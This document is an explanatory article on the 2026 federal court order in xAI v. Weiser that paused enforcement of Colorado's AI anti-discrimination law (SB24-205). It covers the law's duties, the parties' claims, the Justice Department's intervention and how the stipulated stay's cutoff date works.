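# The April 27, 2026 Federal Court Stay of Colorado's AI Law

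## What was Colorado's AI law, and who was suing over it?

Senate Bill 24-205 (SB24-205), widely known as the Colorado AI Act, was a state law against discrimination by artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, but it never took effect. On April 27, 2026, about two months before its start date, a federal magistrate judge in Denver ordered the state's attorney general not to begin enforcing it. The attorney general had agreed to this with the two parties suing him, the AI company xAI and the United States, and the judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

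### Which systems, and what kind of discrimination

Most of the law's duties concerned "high-risk" AI systems. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a system was high-risk, whatever its size or power, if it made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident got education, employment, lending or other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

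The law defined "substantial factor" broadly. An AI output qualified if it assisted in the decision and could change the outcome, and the definition expressly included any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a consumer that served as a basis for the decision. A ranking of job applicants would probably have counted even if a manager read it and then chose whom to interview. The law excluded systems intended for narrow procedural tasks. It covered certain listed technologies, such as spreadsheets, spell-checkers and spam filters, only when they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. The same rule applied to chatbots that answer questions, provided a use policy forbade discriminatory or harmful content.

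The law defined "algorithmic discrimination" as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that resulted from using an AI system and disadvantaged people because of an actual or perceived protected trait. The protected traits were age, color, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited English proficiency, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex, veteran status and any other classification protected by state or federal law.

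Discrimination law distinguishes differential treatment, which is handling people differently because of a trait, from differential impact, which arises when a practice that looks neutral works out worse for one group, whether or not anyone meant it to. Polis objected to the second idea even as he signed the bill. In a statement that xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes at length, he complained that the bill regulated the results of AI use "regardless of intent." The word "unlawful" narrows the definition, since it seems to refer to what other discrimination law already forbids, but it is hard to tell by how much because the statute does not define the word.

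The definition of algorithmic discrimination also had exceptions, and one became central to the lawsuit. It exempted offering, licensing or using a high-risk system for the "sole purpose" of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." (Another exception covered companies testing their own systems for bias.) xAI describes the diversity exception as state approval for a favored kind of discrimination, and in places its complaint quotes the clause without the words "sole purpose." The actual text is narrower, since it covers widening a pool and does not mention choosing among the people in it. An employer that used AI to advertise a job to more people would therefore have had a much stronger claim to the exception than one that used AI to favor some applicants. Still, the clause does treat some uses of protected traits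 more favorably than others, and xAI did not need the broader reading to make that point.

### What companies had to do

SB24-205 imposed separate duties on developers, which build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, which use high-risk ones. For example, a software company that sells a résumé-ranking tool is a developer, and an employer that runs applications through it is a deployer. The law covered only developers and deployers doing business in Colorado.

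Both owed consumers "reasonable care" against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The standard applied to a company's conduct, so a company could have taken reasonable care and still ended up with a tool that discriminated. A company that met the law's more specific requirements, and any rules the attorney general adopted, would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which the attorney general would have needed evidence to overcome.

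For developers, the specific requirements were mostly about documentation. A developer had to give deployers:

- a general statement of the system's foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate ones
- high-level summaries of the types of training data, and an account of the system's limitations, including known or foreseeable risks of discrimination
- a description of how it had evaluated the system before release and what it had done to reduce those risks
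- instructions on how a person should use and monitor the system

The developer also had to post a summary on its website or in a public inventory. If its own testing showed that a deployed system had caused, or probably caused, algorithmic discrimination, the developer had to tell the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days. The same requirement applied if it received a credible report of discrimination from a deployer. The law did not require developers to disclose trade secrets.

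Deployers had more continuing work. Each needed a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each also had to complete an impact assessment, a written review of the system's purpose, its input and output data, its performance, any risk of discrimination it posed and what the deployer had done about that risk. Deployers had to repeat the assessment at least once a year and within 90 days after a substantial modification became available.

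Before making a decision about a consumer, a deployer also had to tell them that it was using a high-risk system and what for. If the decision went against the consumer, the deployer had to give the principal reasons, including how much the AI had contributed and what kind of data it had processed. It also had to let the consumer correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement if they met several other conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. They still had to use reasonable care and give consumers the notices.

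Any company offering an AI system intended to interact with consumers, high-risk or not, also had to make sure consumers knew they were dealing with AI, unless that was obvious.

### Who could enforce it

Only the attorney general could enforce SB24-205. A violation counted as an unfair or deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. According to the Colorado Judicial Branch, the attorney general normally shares public enforcement of that act with county district attorneys, and consumers can sue for damages themselves. But SB24-205 gave the attorney general "exclusive authority" to enforce it and ruled out private lawsuits under the law. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) mentions district attorneys as enforcers too, but the statute's wording rules that out. A rejected job applicant could still bring any claims available under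 older discrimination laws.

The penalties came from the general act. FindLaw's text of its penalty section allows up to $20,000 per violation, or up to $50,000 if the victim is elderly, and counts each consumer or transaction involved as a separate violation. An employer that failed to notify 500 applicants could in theory have faced as much as $10 million in penalties. xAI gives the penalty as $20,000 per violation, though that is the maximum, and adds that the attorney general could also have sought injunctions and legal fees.

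A company accused of violating the law could defend itself by proving that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with a recognized risk management framework. The attorney general could also write rules on the details, from the contents of impact assessments to the conditions of this defense. This let the same official interpret the law and decide whom to pursue under it, which was one of xAI's complaints.

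### How the start date moved

SB24-205 was originally due to take effect on February 1, 2026. In June 2024, weeks after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Philip Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it. In May 2025, Polis and Weiser joined other Colorado officials in asking the legislature to delay the law until January 2027.

They got less than half of that delay. At a special session in August 2025, lawmakers introduced a bill that, according to xAI, would have replaced most of the law with lighter transparency rules. The version the Colorado General Assembly passed, *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), does little except replace "February 1, 2026" with "June 30, 2026" wherever it appears. The bill kept its original title, which refers to increasing transparency for algorithmic systems. Polis signed it on August 28, 2025.

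The duties had not changed when xAI sued on April 9, 2026, less than twelve weeks before the new start date. A working group convened by Polis had published a proposed rewrite in March, but no legislator had introduced it yet. In May, the legislature replaced SB24-205 with SB 26-189, most of which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

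### The parties and the claims

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, a large language model that it sells both as a consumer chatbot and as a set of business products. It is a Nevada company with its headquarters in Palo Alto, California, and no offices in Colorado. To challenge the law it had to show that the law applied to it, and so its complaint argues at some length that it was a developer (it has customers in Colorado) and that Grok was a high-risk system (people use it in consequential decisions).

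xAI's consumer terms forbid using Grok to make high-stakes automated decisions about matters such as credit, jobs and housing. Its terms for business customers contain no such express ban, and the company alleges that businesses in health care and legal services already use Grok to help with decisions. xAI also says it was not a deployer, which limits its case to the law's rules for developers. It asked the court to declare SB24-205 unconstitutional and to bar the attorney general from enforcing it against xAI. It did not ask for an order protecting other companies.

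xAI sued Weiser, a Democrat, "in his official capacity," meaning that the suit was aimed at his office rather than at him personally. States are generally immune from private suits in federal court, so plaintiffs usually sue the official who would enforce the law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) lists the case under *Ex parte Young*, the 1908 Supreme Court decision that allows such suits. Weiser had to defend SB24-205 even though he had called it "really problematic" in August 2025 and said that it needed fixing. He had not, however, ruled out enforcing it.

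On April 24, 2026, the United States joined the case as an intervenor, an outsider whom the court admits as a party to an existing case. President Trump had singled out Colorado's law in an executive order the previous December and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes the intervention as his administration's first step in court to limit states' power to regulate AI. The government based its complaint on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and challenged a part of the law that xAI had not. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's excerpt, the government argued that deployers, fearing liability, would adjust their systems by demographic group until disparities between groups disappeared.

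xAI's own case has six claims under four constitutional provisions. Two invoke the First Amendment: xAI argues that the duty of reasonable care would force it to change what Grok says, and that the disclosure requirements would compel the company itself to speak. Two more invoke the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade among the states and which courts also read as a limit on state laws. Here xAI objects that Colorado was regulating business done wholly outside its borders, and that the burden on interstate commerce far outweighed any local benefit. The fifth claim relies on the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment and attacks terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" as too vague to follow. The last relies on the same amendment's Equal Protection Clause and is directed at the diversity exception.

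Legislators had foreseen an objection about speech. SB24-205 provides that it imposes no obligation that adversely affects anyone's rights, including freedom of speech under the First Amendment. That clause would have been too general to help a company much in working out which duties it could safely ignore.

### The court terms

xAI ultimately wanted a permanent injunction, a final order forbidding enforcement of the law. Getting one can take years, so a plaintiff who cannot wait asks for a preliminary injunction, which forbids conduct while the lawsuit is pending. A judge grants one only after weighing how likely the plaintiff is to win, what harm each side would suffer and where the public interest lies. xAI's complaint asked for preliminary relief, but a plaintiff also has to file a separate motion for it, and xAI had not done so when the court acted on April 27.

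A stay is a pause, most often in a court's own proceedings, so that deadlines stop running while the parties wait for something else to happen. A stay can also pause enforcement of a law, and the April 27 order did both. The order grew out of a stipulation, an agreement between opposing parties that they file with the court. Because a stipulation leaves the judge no dispute to resolve on the points it covers, an order based on one gives little sign of how the judge would have ruled if the parties had disagreed.

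Cyrus Y. Chung, who signed the order, is a magistrate judge. The district judges of a federal court appoint magistrate judges for fixed terms to take on part of the court's work. A magistrate judge can handle an entire civil case, including the final judgment, only if every party consents. The clerk first assigned xAI's suit to Chung on that basis. On April 14, xAI filed a form reporting that not all the parties consented, and the case went to Chief Judge Daniel D. Domenico, a district judge. According to the docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Domenico referred scheduling, discovery and other motions that would not dispose of the case back to Chung the same day. Chung could also hold hearings and recommend rulings on motions that would dispose of the case, but Domenico would decide them.

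## How did the attorney general come to agree not to enforce the law?

Weiser had been asking for a delay to SB24-205 since May 2025, and in April 2026 Colorado's legislators were again trying to rewrite it. xAI wanted an assurance that he would not enforce the law against the company in the meantime. On April 24, fifteen days after xAI sued, xAI and Weiser asked the court to approve a pause. The United States, which had joined the case earlier that day, then filed a revised version of the joint request, and Chung granted it on April 27.

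### The schedule before the deal

For its first two weeks, the case moved at an ordinary pace, which would not have produced a ruling by June 30, when the law was due to take effect. Weiser waived formal service of the complaint, which gave him 60 days to respond under the federal rules instead of 21. His answer was due on June 12, according to the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Chung set a scheduling conference for June 16, but the judge and lawyers would have spent it mostly on working out a timetable and would not have argued the constitutional issues.

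xAI could have sought an earlier ruling by moving for a preliminary injunction. Had it done so in early May, Weiser would have had a few weeks to defend the law in detail while legislators were deciding how much of it to keep. The judge might then have ruled on provisions that were about to disappear.

### A rewrite without a bill

On March 17, the working group that Polis had convened published a draft to replace SB24-205. In *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, Cole describes the draft as a fundamental rewrite that dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the developers' chain of disclosures and the diversity exception. The draft covered "automated decision making technology" only where it "materially influences" a consequential decision, a stricter test than the 2024 law's "substantial factor."

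A company using such technology would have had to:

- notify the consumer at the point of interaction
- explain an unfavorable decision in plain language within 30 days
- let the consumer correct wrong data and ask for human review
- keep records for three years

The attorney general would have remained the only enforcer, but companies would have had 90 days to fix a violation before facing penalties. Bloomberg Government reported that under the draft, a developer would have been liable if its tool produced discriminatory outcomes when a deployer used it as designed. The deployer would have been liable instead if it had altered the tool or used it in a way the developer did not intend.

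This draft would have removed much of what xAI was challenging, including the diversity exception and the duty of care at the center of its speech claims. xAI's Commerce Clause arguments might still have applied, since they concern Colorado's power over business outside the state.

The governor's office said that both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported the proposal, but no legislator had introduced it as a bill by late April, and the session was to end on May 13. Senator Rodriguez had written a competing draft that would have required the attorney general to adopt rules by December 31, 2026, according to The Gazette's *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). One sticking point was the draft's requirement that developers and deployers keep documentation, change logs and notices of updates for three years.

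State Representative Brianna Titone, a co-sponsor of SB24-205, told Bloomberg that waiting until the end of a session was "par for the course" on a subject this complicated. The 2024 law had also come late in that year's session. She correctly predicted that legislators would pass a rewrite before June 30, but nobody could have relied on that in April, because the legislature had tried twice in 2025 to revise the law and had only moved its start date.

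### What Weiser disliked about the law

Weiser had doubts about the law almost from its signing. In an open letter dated June 13, 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) promised to narrow the law to the highest-risk systems and to shift its burden from smaller companies that use AI inside ordinary software to the developers of high-risk systems. They also wanted to replace proactive disclosures with investigations by the attorney general after the fact, and they were "open to delays" if these helped align Colorado's rules with other states'.

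Weiser was blunter a year later. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025), he told a state senate committee that a pending bill to amend the law was inadequate. If legislators could not fix the problems before the session ended, he wanted them to delay the law by a year. He thought they had passed it in 2024 with too little time for reflection and feedback.

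Most of his specific complaints concerned deployers. He argued that more and more ordinary software contains AI, so the law would reach many organizations that were unprepared for it. He said impact assessments could be costly and suggested that deployers might at first only have to disclose that they were using AI in consequential decisions. He also wanted an exemption for start-ups. Even with the pending bill's changes, he said, the deployers' obligations would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his office.

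xAI quotes this history in its complaint, and it helps explain why Weiser was willing to make a deal. But he did not share the plaintiffs' main objection. He and his co-authors had written in 2024 that discrimination was "illegal and wrong" and that businesses should answer for it, whereas xAI and the Justice Department objected to the law's whole approach to preventing discrimination. Weiser also wanted to put more of the burden on developers, and xAI was suing as a developer. A law written to his taste might have left the company with a good deal to complain about.

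He also did not oppose state regulation in general. He told the committee that a national law would be better, but that Congress had failed to lead, which left states to choose between a "second best strategy" and doing nothing.

### How the Justice Department got in

The federal government had been preparing for a case like this since December 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the order as setting up a process to discourage, challenge and potentially preempt (override with federal law) state AI laws. Trump gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and flag them to the Justice Department's new AI Litigation Task Force.

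Colorado's law was the only one he named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). He accused it of forcing AI models to give false results to avoid treating protected groups unequally or affecting them unequally. The Commerce Department had still not released its list by April 29, when Cooper, Weaver and colleagues wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) for the law firm Jenner & Block.

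xAI's suit gave the government an easy way into court. An outsider who wants to join a lawsuit usually has to persuade the judge that it has a sufficient stake. But 42 U.S.C. § 2000h-2, part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is "of general public importance." Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche signed a one-page certificate on April 24, and the department filed its motion the same day. Domenico had little to decide. He noted that xAI had brought an equal protection claim, that Blanche had certified the case and that fifteen days after the complaint was soon enough, and he granted the motion within hours.

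Weiser did not oppose it. He would have had little chance of keeping the government out, given how the statute is worded.

The Justice Department's right to join the case depended on the last of xAI's six claims, which alleged a violation of equal protection. If xAI had sued only over speech, interstate commerce and vagueness, the department would have needed another basis for joining. This may be why it limited its own complaint to equal protection, even though the executive order had listed the Commerce Clause and preemption as grounds for the task force to use.

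It is not clear whether the task force was behind the intervention. Cole counts the filing among the task force's first visible actions, but Cooper and colleagues point out that the department did not mention the task force in its announcement.

That Justice Department announcement (2026) was openly political. Harmeet Dhillon, head of the department's Civil Rights Division, said that states could not make AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). Brett Shumate, head of its Civil Division, described laws like Colorado's as a threat to national and economic security. Mekelburg (2026) reported the news in *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* shortly before 11 a.m. in Denver, and Weiser's office declined to comment.

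### Two joint motions in one day

Later that Friday, after the United States had entered the case, xAI and Weiser filed a joint motion (document 18 on the docket). They asked the court to cancel the June 16 conference, suspend the deadlines and record their stipulation to pause enforcement. Domenico referred the motion to Chung without ruling on it, although Cole reported that he had approved the pause that day.

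The United States then filed a second joint motion under the same title (document 22). *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) calls it the "Revised Joint Motion." Chung granted it on April 27 and denied the original as moot, meaning that it no longer needed a ruling.

One fairly obvious reason for a second motion is that xAI and Weiser had filed the first as a two-party agreement, and the case now had a third party whose deadlines they were asking the court to suspend.

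The other reason seems to have been the scope of Weiser's promise. The Gazette reported that he promised in "the April 24 motion" not to start enforcement against xAI, but it did not specify which of the two motions it meant. Cooper and colleagues also describe an agreement not to enforce the law "against xAI," and they do not mention the April 27 order, which suggests they were working from the first motion. The order forbids Weiser to start enforcement over alleged violations and does not limit this to violations by xAI. On May 1, Shumate wrote that Colorado had agreed not to enforce the law against "ANY AI company," according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026).

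The simplest explanation is that the original motion protected only xAI, and the revised one extended that protection to everybody. The United States probably asked for the change, since it filed the revised version and had no particular reason to favor one company over its competitors. Weiser may not have minded, because sparing Elon Musk's company while investigating smaller ones would have been hard to defend, especially while he was running for governor.

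### What he promised and what he only intended

Weiser made two kinds of commitment on April 24, and press accounts tended to merge them. StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026) quotes the statements of intention from the motion filed jointly with the Justice Department. Weiser did "not intend to promulgate rules" under the old law or a new one until the legislative session ended, because the legislature might replace or amend SB24-205. He also did not intend to enforce either law until he had finished the rules.

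These statements described his plans. If he had changed his mind in June and opened an investigation, the statements alone would not have given xAI a court order to enforce against him.

The stipulation was a firmer commitment. Weiser agreed not to begin enforcement, including investigations, for violations occurring up to two weeks after the court ruled on xAI's future motion for a preliminary injunction. Once Chung adopted the stipulation as an order, Weiser could not simply change his mind. xAI also agreed to file that motion within 28 days after Weiser formally adopted his rules.

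The statements of intention would probably have been enough to get companies past June 30 without enforcement. Weiser would have had only 48 days between the end of the session and that date to propose rules, take public comment and adopt final ones. xAI needed the stipulation to protect it from later enforcement. Without it, Weiser could have finished his rules in, say, early 2027 and then sought penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, going back to the previous summer.

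The arrangement also gave Weiser a lot of control over timing. SB24-205 allowed but did not require him to write rules, so under that law he could have delayed xAI's deadline by delaying the rules. Rodriguez's draft set a fixed date for adopting the rules, which would have taken away much of that control.

### What each side got out of it

None of the parties has explained its bargaining in any detail, so most of what follows is inference from their positions.

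xAI got protection from enforcement without having to prove its case for a preliminary injunction. It had recently tried that elsewhere and failed. In December 2025 it sued to block California's AB 2013, a law requiring transparency about AI training data. The trial court refused to issue a preliminary injunction, and xAI's appeal was pending when it made the Colorado deal.

The agreement also meant that xAI did not have to explain that spring why it had waited almost 23 months after the Colorado law passed to sue. A later case shows that such a delay can matter. In July 2026, xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court denied a preliminary injunction mainly because xAI had waited three months after the law passed to sue, and also because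 it had not shown irreparable harm. The comparison is imperfect, because xAI asked for emergency relief three days before the Minnesota law took effect, but sued nearly twelve weeks before Colorado's was due to. Weiser's lawyers could still have raised the delay.

In return, xAI gave up the chance of an early ruling that SB24-205 was unconstitutional, which it could have cited against similar laws in other states. It may not have expected such a ruling before the legislature acted.

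Weiser gained time and avoided filing a full defense of a law whose flaws he had described for nearly two years. His testimony would have made that defense awkward, although a badly designed law can still be constitutional. He also avoided the risk of an early loss, which could have made any replacement law harder to defend.

The attorney general gave up little at first, because he did not plan to enforce the law before he had rules. He would have given up more once the rules were final, because he could not have acted on new violations until two weeks after the court ruled, however long that took.

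Weiser did not concede that the law was unconstitutional when he agreed not to enforce it. Nor did he accept a judgment against it, as states sometimes do to end lawsuits. He had not filed an answer, so he had neither admitted nor denied xAI's allegations. The parties expected to litigate the constitutional questions later, so they agreed on when xAI would file its motion.

In a section headed "A defendant who stopped defending," Cole raises a fair objection to how the attorney general got his delay. The legislature had refused him the full delay he wanted in 2025, but the stipulation gave him an open-ended one by agreement with the parties suing him.

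Attorneys general have broad discretion over when to enforce a law, so Weiser could have held off without asking any court. He could then have reconsidered if serious complaints arrived, but he gave up that option by making the agreement. The best justification for giving it up is that a rewrite of the law was pending in the legislature. That justification would look weaker if the session had ended without a bill, because the agreement would then have suspended enforcement of a law that the legislature had chosen to leave in place.

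### How people reacted

News outlets disagreed about who had stopped the law. Law360's *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026) lists its report under a headline in which the attorney general "agrees to pause" enforcement. The Gazette and NTD credited the judge in their headlines, which made the order sound as if the state had lost a contested hearing.

Shumate went further, calling the pause a "huge win for the American people" and writing that Colorado had "immediately caved." The timing only partly supports him. The two motions came on the same day as the Justice Department's intervention, but xAI and Weiser had their own agreement and a proposed order ready to file within hours. They had probably been negotiating before that Friday, although Weiser may have known that the department would intervene. He had also wanted a delay long before the department took an interest in the case. The intervention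 more plausibly explains why the pause came to cover every company than why there was a pause at all.

The main criticism came from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil rights nonprofit in Washington. Travis Hall, its director for state engagement, told StateScoop that the delay could hurt Coloradans by failing to prevent "the real and documented harms of AI" in decisions about their lives and livelihoods. He acknowledged that many groups were trying to improve the law through legislation, but he argued that it had to keep its core protection against discrimination by opaque systems in housing, jobs, education and health care, and that this protection was long overdue. His organization also complained that officials were delaying these protections "once again."

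Coloradans lost no existing protection, because SB24-205 had never been in force and older discrimination laws still applied. Hall's objection is strongest on the notices and explanations the law required. Rejected job applicants often have no way of knowing that software played a part in the decision, which makes it hard for them to bring a discrimination claim over its use. SB24-205 would have required employers to tell applicants, but during the pause the state would not penalize those that did not.

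The main argument for waiting was that it would avoid waste. If the law had taken effect on schedule and the legislature had then replaced it, companies would have paid for impact assessments and risk programs that they might not need a few months later, and Weiser's staff would have written rules for provisions that would soon be repealed.

Weiser had also warned in 2025 that moving too early could put Colorado at a competitive disadvantage. People who shared that worry could point to the data-analysis company Palantir, which had announced it was moving its headquarters from Denver to a Miami suburb. The Gazette reported that Palantir had listed Colorado's AI rules among the business risks in its annual reports for 2024 and 2025. This is weak evidence that the law drove Palantir away, because companies list many risks in such reports and Palantir gave few details about its reasons for leaving.

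Hall's side could fairly reply that officials had also justified delay in 2025 by promising a rewrite, and that no rewrite had followed. By late April 2026, however, two drafts were circulating, one with the governor's backing, and the session had about two weeks left, so it would soon be clear whether the legislature would act.

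## What did the order of April 27 say?

Chung entered the order on Monday, April 27, the same day Domenico referred the revised motion to him, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket. It consists of a brief statement of reasons and four numbered paragraphs of instructions, and only the order's last paragraph runs onto a second page. Both joint motions came with a proposed order attached, so the parties probably drafted much of the wording.

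### The four paragraphs

In paragraph 1, Chung ordered that Weiser "shall not initiate enforcement," including by opening an investigation. The ban applies to alleged violations of SB24-205 that "occurred or may occur on or before 14 days after" the court rules on xAI's forthcoming motion for a preliminary injunction. It also applies to violations of any law "enacted during this legislative session" that replaces or amends SB24-205, although nobody had introduced such a bill yet.

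The order covered investigations as well as lawsuits, which gave companies a good deal more protection than a ban on lawsuits alone would have. A company under investigation may have to hire lawyers and hand over documents long before anyone shows that it broke the law.

Paragraph 1 did not stop Weiser from writing rules. Chung also did not order Weiser to follow his stated plans to hold off on rules and enforcement, and he did not change the law's start date. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the law as "effectively frozen," which was a fair description of its enforcement, but the law's duties would still have taken effect on June 30 if the legislature had done nothing.

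Paragraph 2 requires xAI to file its motion for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after final adoption of the attorney general's rules and, "if necessary," to amend its complaint by the same deadline. A plaintiff can normally choose whether to seek a preliminary injunction, but xAI had agreed to do so and Chung made it an obligation. Providing for an amended complaint was a sensible precaution, because xAI had challenged particular provisions of SB24-205 and would need a new complaint if the legislature removed them. Chung gave the United States no similar instruction, although it had filed its own complaint against the same law.

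The wording of paragraph 2 caused some confusion about when the 28 days begin. They begin once the attorney general has formally adopted rules "implementing SB24-205 or any legislation that may replace or amend" it. HR Dive (2026) and Bloomberg Government took this to mean that either new rules or new legislation would start the 28 days. On that reading, the period would have begun when Polis signed the replacement law on May 14, and xAI's motion would have been due on June 11.

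The whole phrase makes more sense as a reference to rules, whether they implement the old law or a new one. The joint motion, as StateScoop quotes it, has Weiser discussing "rules implementing SB24-205 or any legislation replacing or amending SB24-205," where the rules would clearly implement the legislation. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, also describes the parties as waiting for rules under the existing law or its successor. Later events also support this reading. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, last updated on November 16, shows no injunction motion from xAI and no sign of a complaint about a missed deadline.

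Paragraph 3 pauses the lawsuit itself. Chung cancelled the June 16 scheduling conference and stayed "all case management and other deadlines" until the court resolves xAI's motion. Weiser therefore no longer had to answer xAI's complaint by June 12, and the parties no longer had to submit a proposed schedule a week before the conference.

In paragraph 4, Chung denied the original joint motion as moot. Some accounts confused that motion with the one he granted. MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026), published the same day, describes the approved request as a joint motion from xAI and the Colorado attorney general. That description fits the motion Chung denied, whereas the one he granted also included the United States.

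### The reasons, in one sentence

Chung found "good cause" for the stay after considering five factors from *String Cheese Incident, LLC v. Stylus Shows, Inc.*, a 2006 decision by the same federal court. (The plaintiff was the company of a Colorado jam band.) Judges in the district routinely use these factors to decide whether to pause part of a lawsuit. Hegarty, in *Order* (2021), sets them out in full, and Chung dealt with all five in a single sentence:

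| What the factor concerns | What Chung found |
|---|---|
| The plaintiff's interest in moving quickly, and any harm to it from delay | A stay "will not prejudice the plaintiff, who does not oppose the motion" |
| The burden on the defendant | It "will avoid burdening the parties with the costs of litigating" |
| The court's convenience | It "promotes judicial economy and efficiency" |
| The interests of people outside the lawsuit | It "does not negatively impact nonparties" |
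| The public interest | It "is in the public interest" |

The sentence reads like stock language. It describes the plaintiff as not opposing the motion, which would fit the usual situation, where a defendant wants a delay and the plaintiff may object. Here the plaintiff, xAI, was one of the parties asking for the stay. The sentence also mentions only one plaintiff, although the United States had joined the case on xAI's side three days earlier.

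Such brief treatment is proper when everyone agrees. Judges look harder at the factors when there is a dispute, and a party asking for a stay can then easily lose. *Xtomic, LLC v. Active Release Techniques, LLC et al*, a copyright case in the same court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, notes that judges there generally disfavor stays. In *OrbitCom, Inc. v. Qwest Communications Corporation*, another case in that court, the parties had agreed to an earlier stay while the court resolved questions about its jurisdiction. The judge turned to the five factors once the parties disagreed about whether a stay should continue.

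In January 2021, Hegarty, another magistrate judge in the district, denied a disputed request for a stay. A drug company wanted to put off discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, while it argued that a patent case against it belonged in Texas. Hegarty found that the company had not identified any specific harm from going ahead, and that the plaintiff's interest in starting outweighed any burden on the company. He also found that a delay would not save the court work and that the remaining factors favored neither side.

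None of the five factors concerns whether the challenged law is constitutional, so Chung had no need to consider whether SB24-205 violated free speech or equal protection, and he did not discuss either. Those questions would come up on xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction, when a judge would have to assess the company's chances of winning.

The factors also come from a much smaller kind of dispute. According to *Xtomic*, the judge in *String Cheese* approved a 30-day pause in discovery while the court considered whether it had jurisdiction over the defendant. The people outside the lawsuit in a case like that might be a few witnesses, whereas in xAI's case they included every Colorado resident whom SB24-205 would have entitled to a notice or an explanation.

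Chung did not explain why the stay would not hurt those people, and nobody in the case was arguing on their behalf. His finding is easy to defend for the period before June 30, since the law gave them nothing until then. It is harder to defend for the period after, at least without discussing the objection that Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology had raised about delay. Chung could have answered that the legislature was about to rewrite the law or that older discrimination laws still applied, and he may have had such reasons in mind, but the order does not include them.

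### How the cutoff date works

An example makes the timing easier to follow. All four dates here are invented, but the intervals of 28 and 14 days come from the order:

- **December 15, 2026:** the attorney general adopts final rules.
- **January 12, 2027:** xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction is due.
- **March 1, 2027:** the court rules on the motion.
- **March 15, 2027:** the cutoff date arrives.

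Suppose xAI breaks one of the law's requirements on February 10 and again on March 16. The court denies xAI's motion on March 1. The attorney general learns about both violations in April.

Under the literal wording of paragraph 1, he could investigate what happened on March 16 but not on February 10. The protection depends on when a violation occurred, so it covers the February one even though he discovered it after the cutoff date. It applies even though xAI lost, because Chung tied the cutoff date to "a ruling" on the motion, whichever side won. If xAI had won, the cutoff date would still have been March 15, and the new injunction would have protected the company from then on.

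The lawsuit would resume before the cutoff date. Paragraph 3 pauses the case only until the court resolves the motion, which happens on March 1 in the example. For the next two weeks, the parties could be litigating while new violations were still protected.

Nobody can know the cutoff date until the court rules. If the court ruled on March 1, a company that had delayed complying as long as possible would learn that day that it had two weeks left. The order does not explain the extra 14 days. The parties may have included them to give such companies time to comply, and they would also give the losing side time to ask an appeals court for emergency relief.

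A slow decision would lengthen the protection. If the court in the example took until June 1 to rule, the cutoff date would move to June 15, extending the protection to another three months of conduct. xAI would have little reason to press for a quick ruling, unless it wanted a decision on the constitutional questions that it could use elsewhere.

### Was the protection only temporary?

The main difficulty with the literal reading is that the title of the motion Chung granted includes a "Stipulation to *Temporarily* Stay Enforcement" (emphasis added). If the attorney general can never pursue the February 10 violation, the stay has permanently ended enforcement for that violation. The title might lead a reader to expect a more modest stay, under which Weiser had to wait until the cutoff date but could then investigate everything that had happened since the law took effect.

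Published accounts support both readings. Cooper and colleagues describe an agreement not to enforce the law "pending the court's resolution" of xAI's motion, which sounds like a promise to wait. But they seem to have been describing the original motion, so their wording is weak evidence about the order. Bloomberg Government reported that violations up to the 14th day would be "protected from penalties and investigation." A Baker McKenzie article first says that Colorado will not start investigations while the case remains stayed, but later describes the ban as covering violations that occurred up to the cutoff date.

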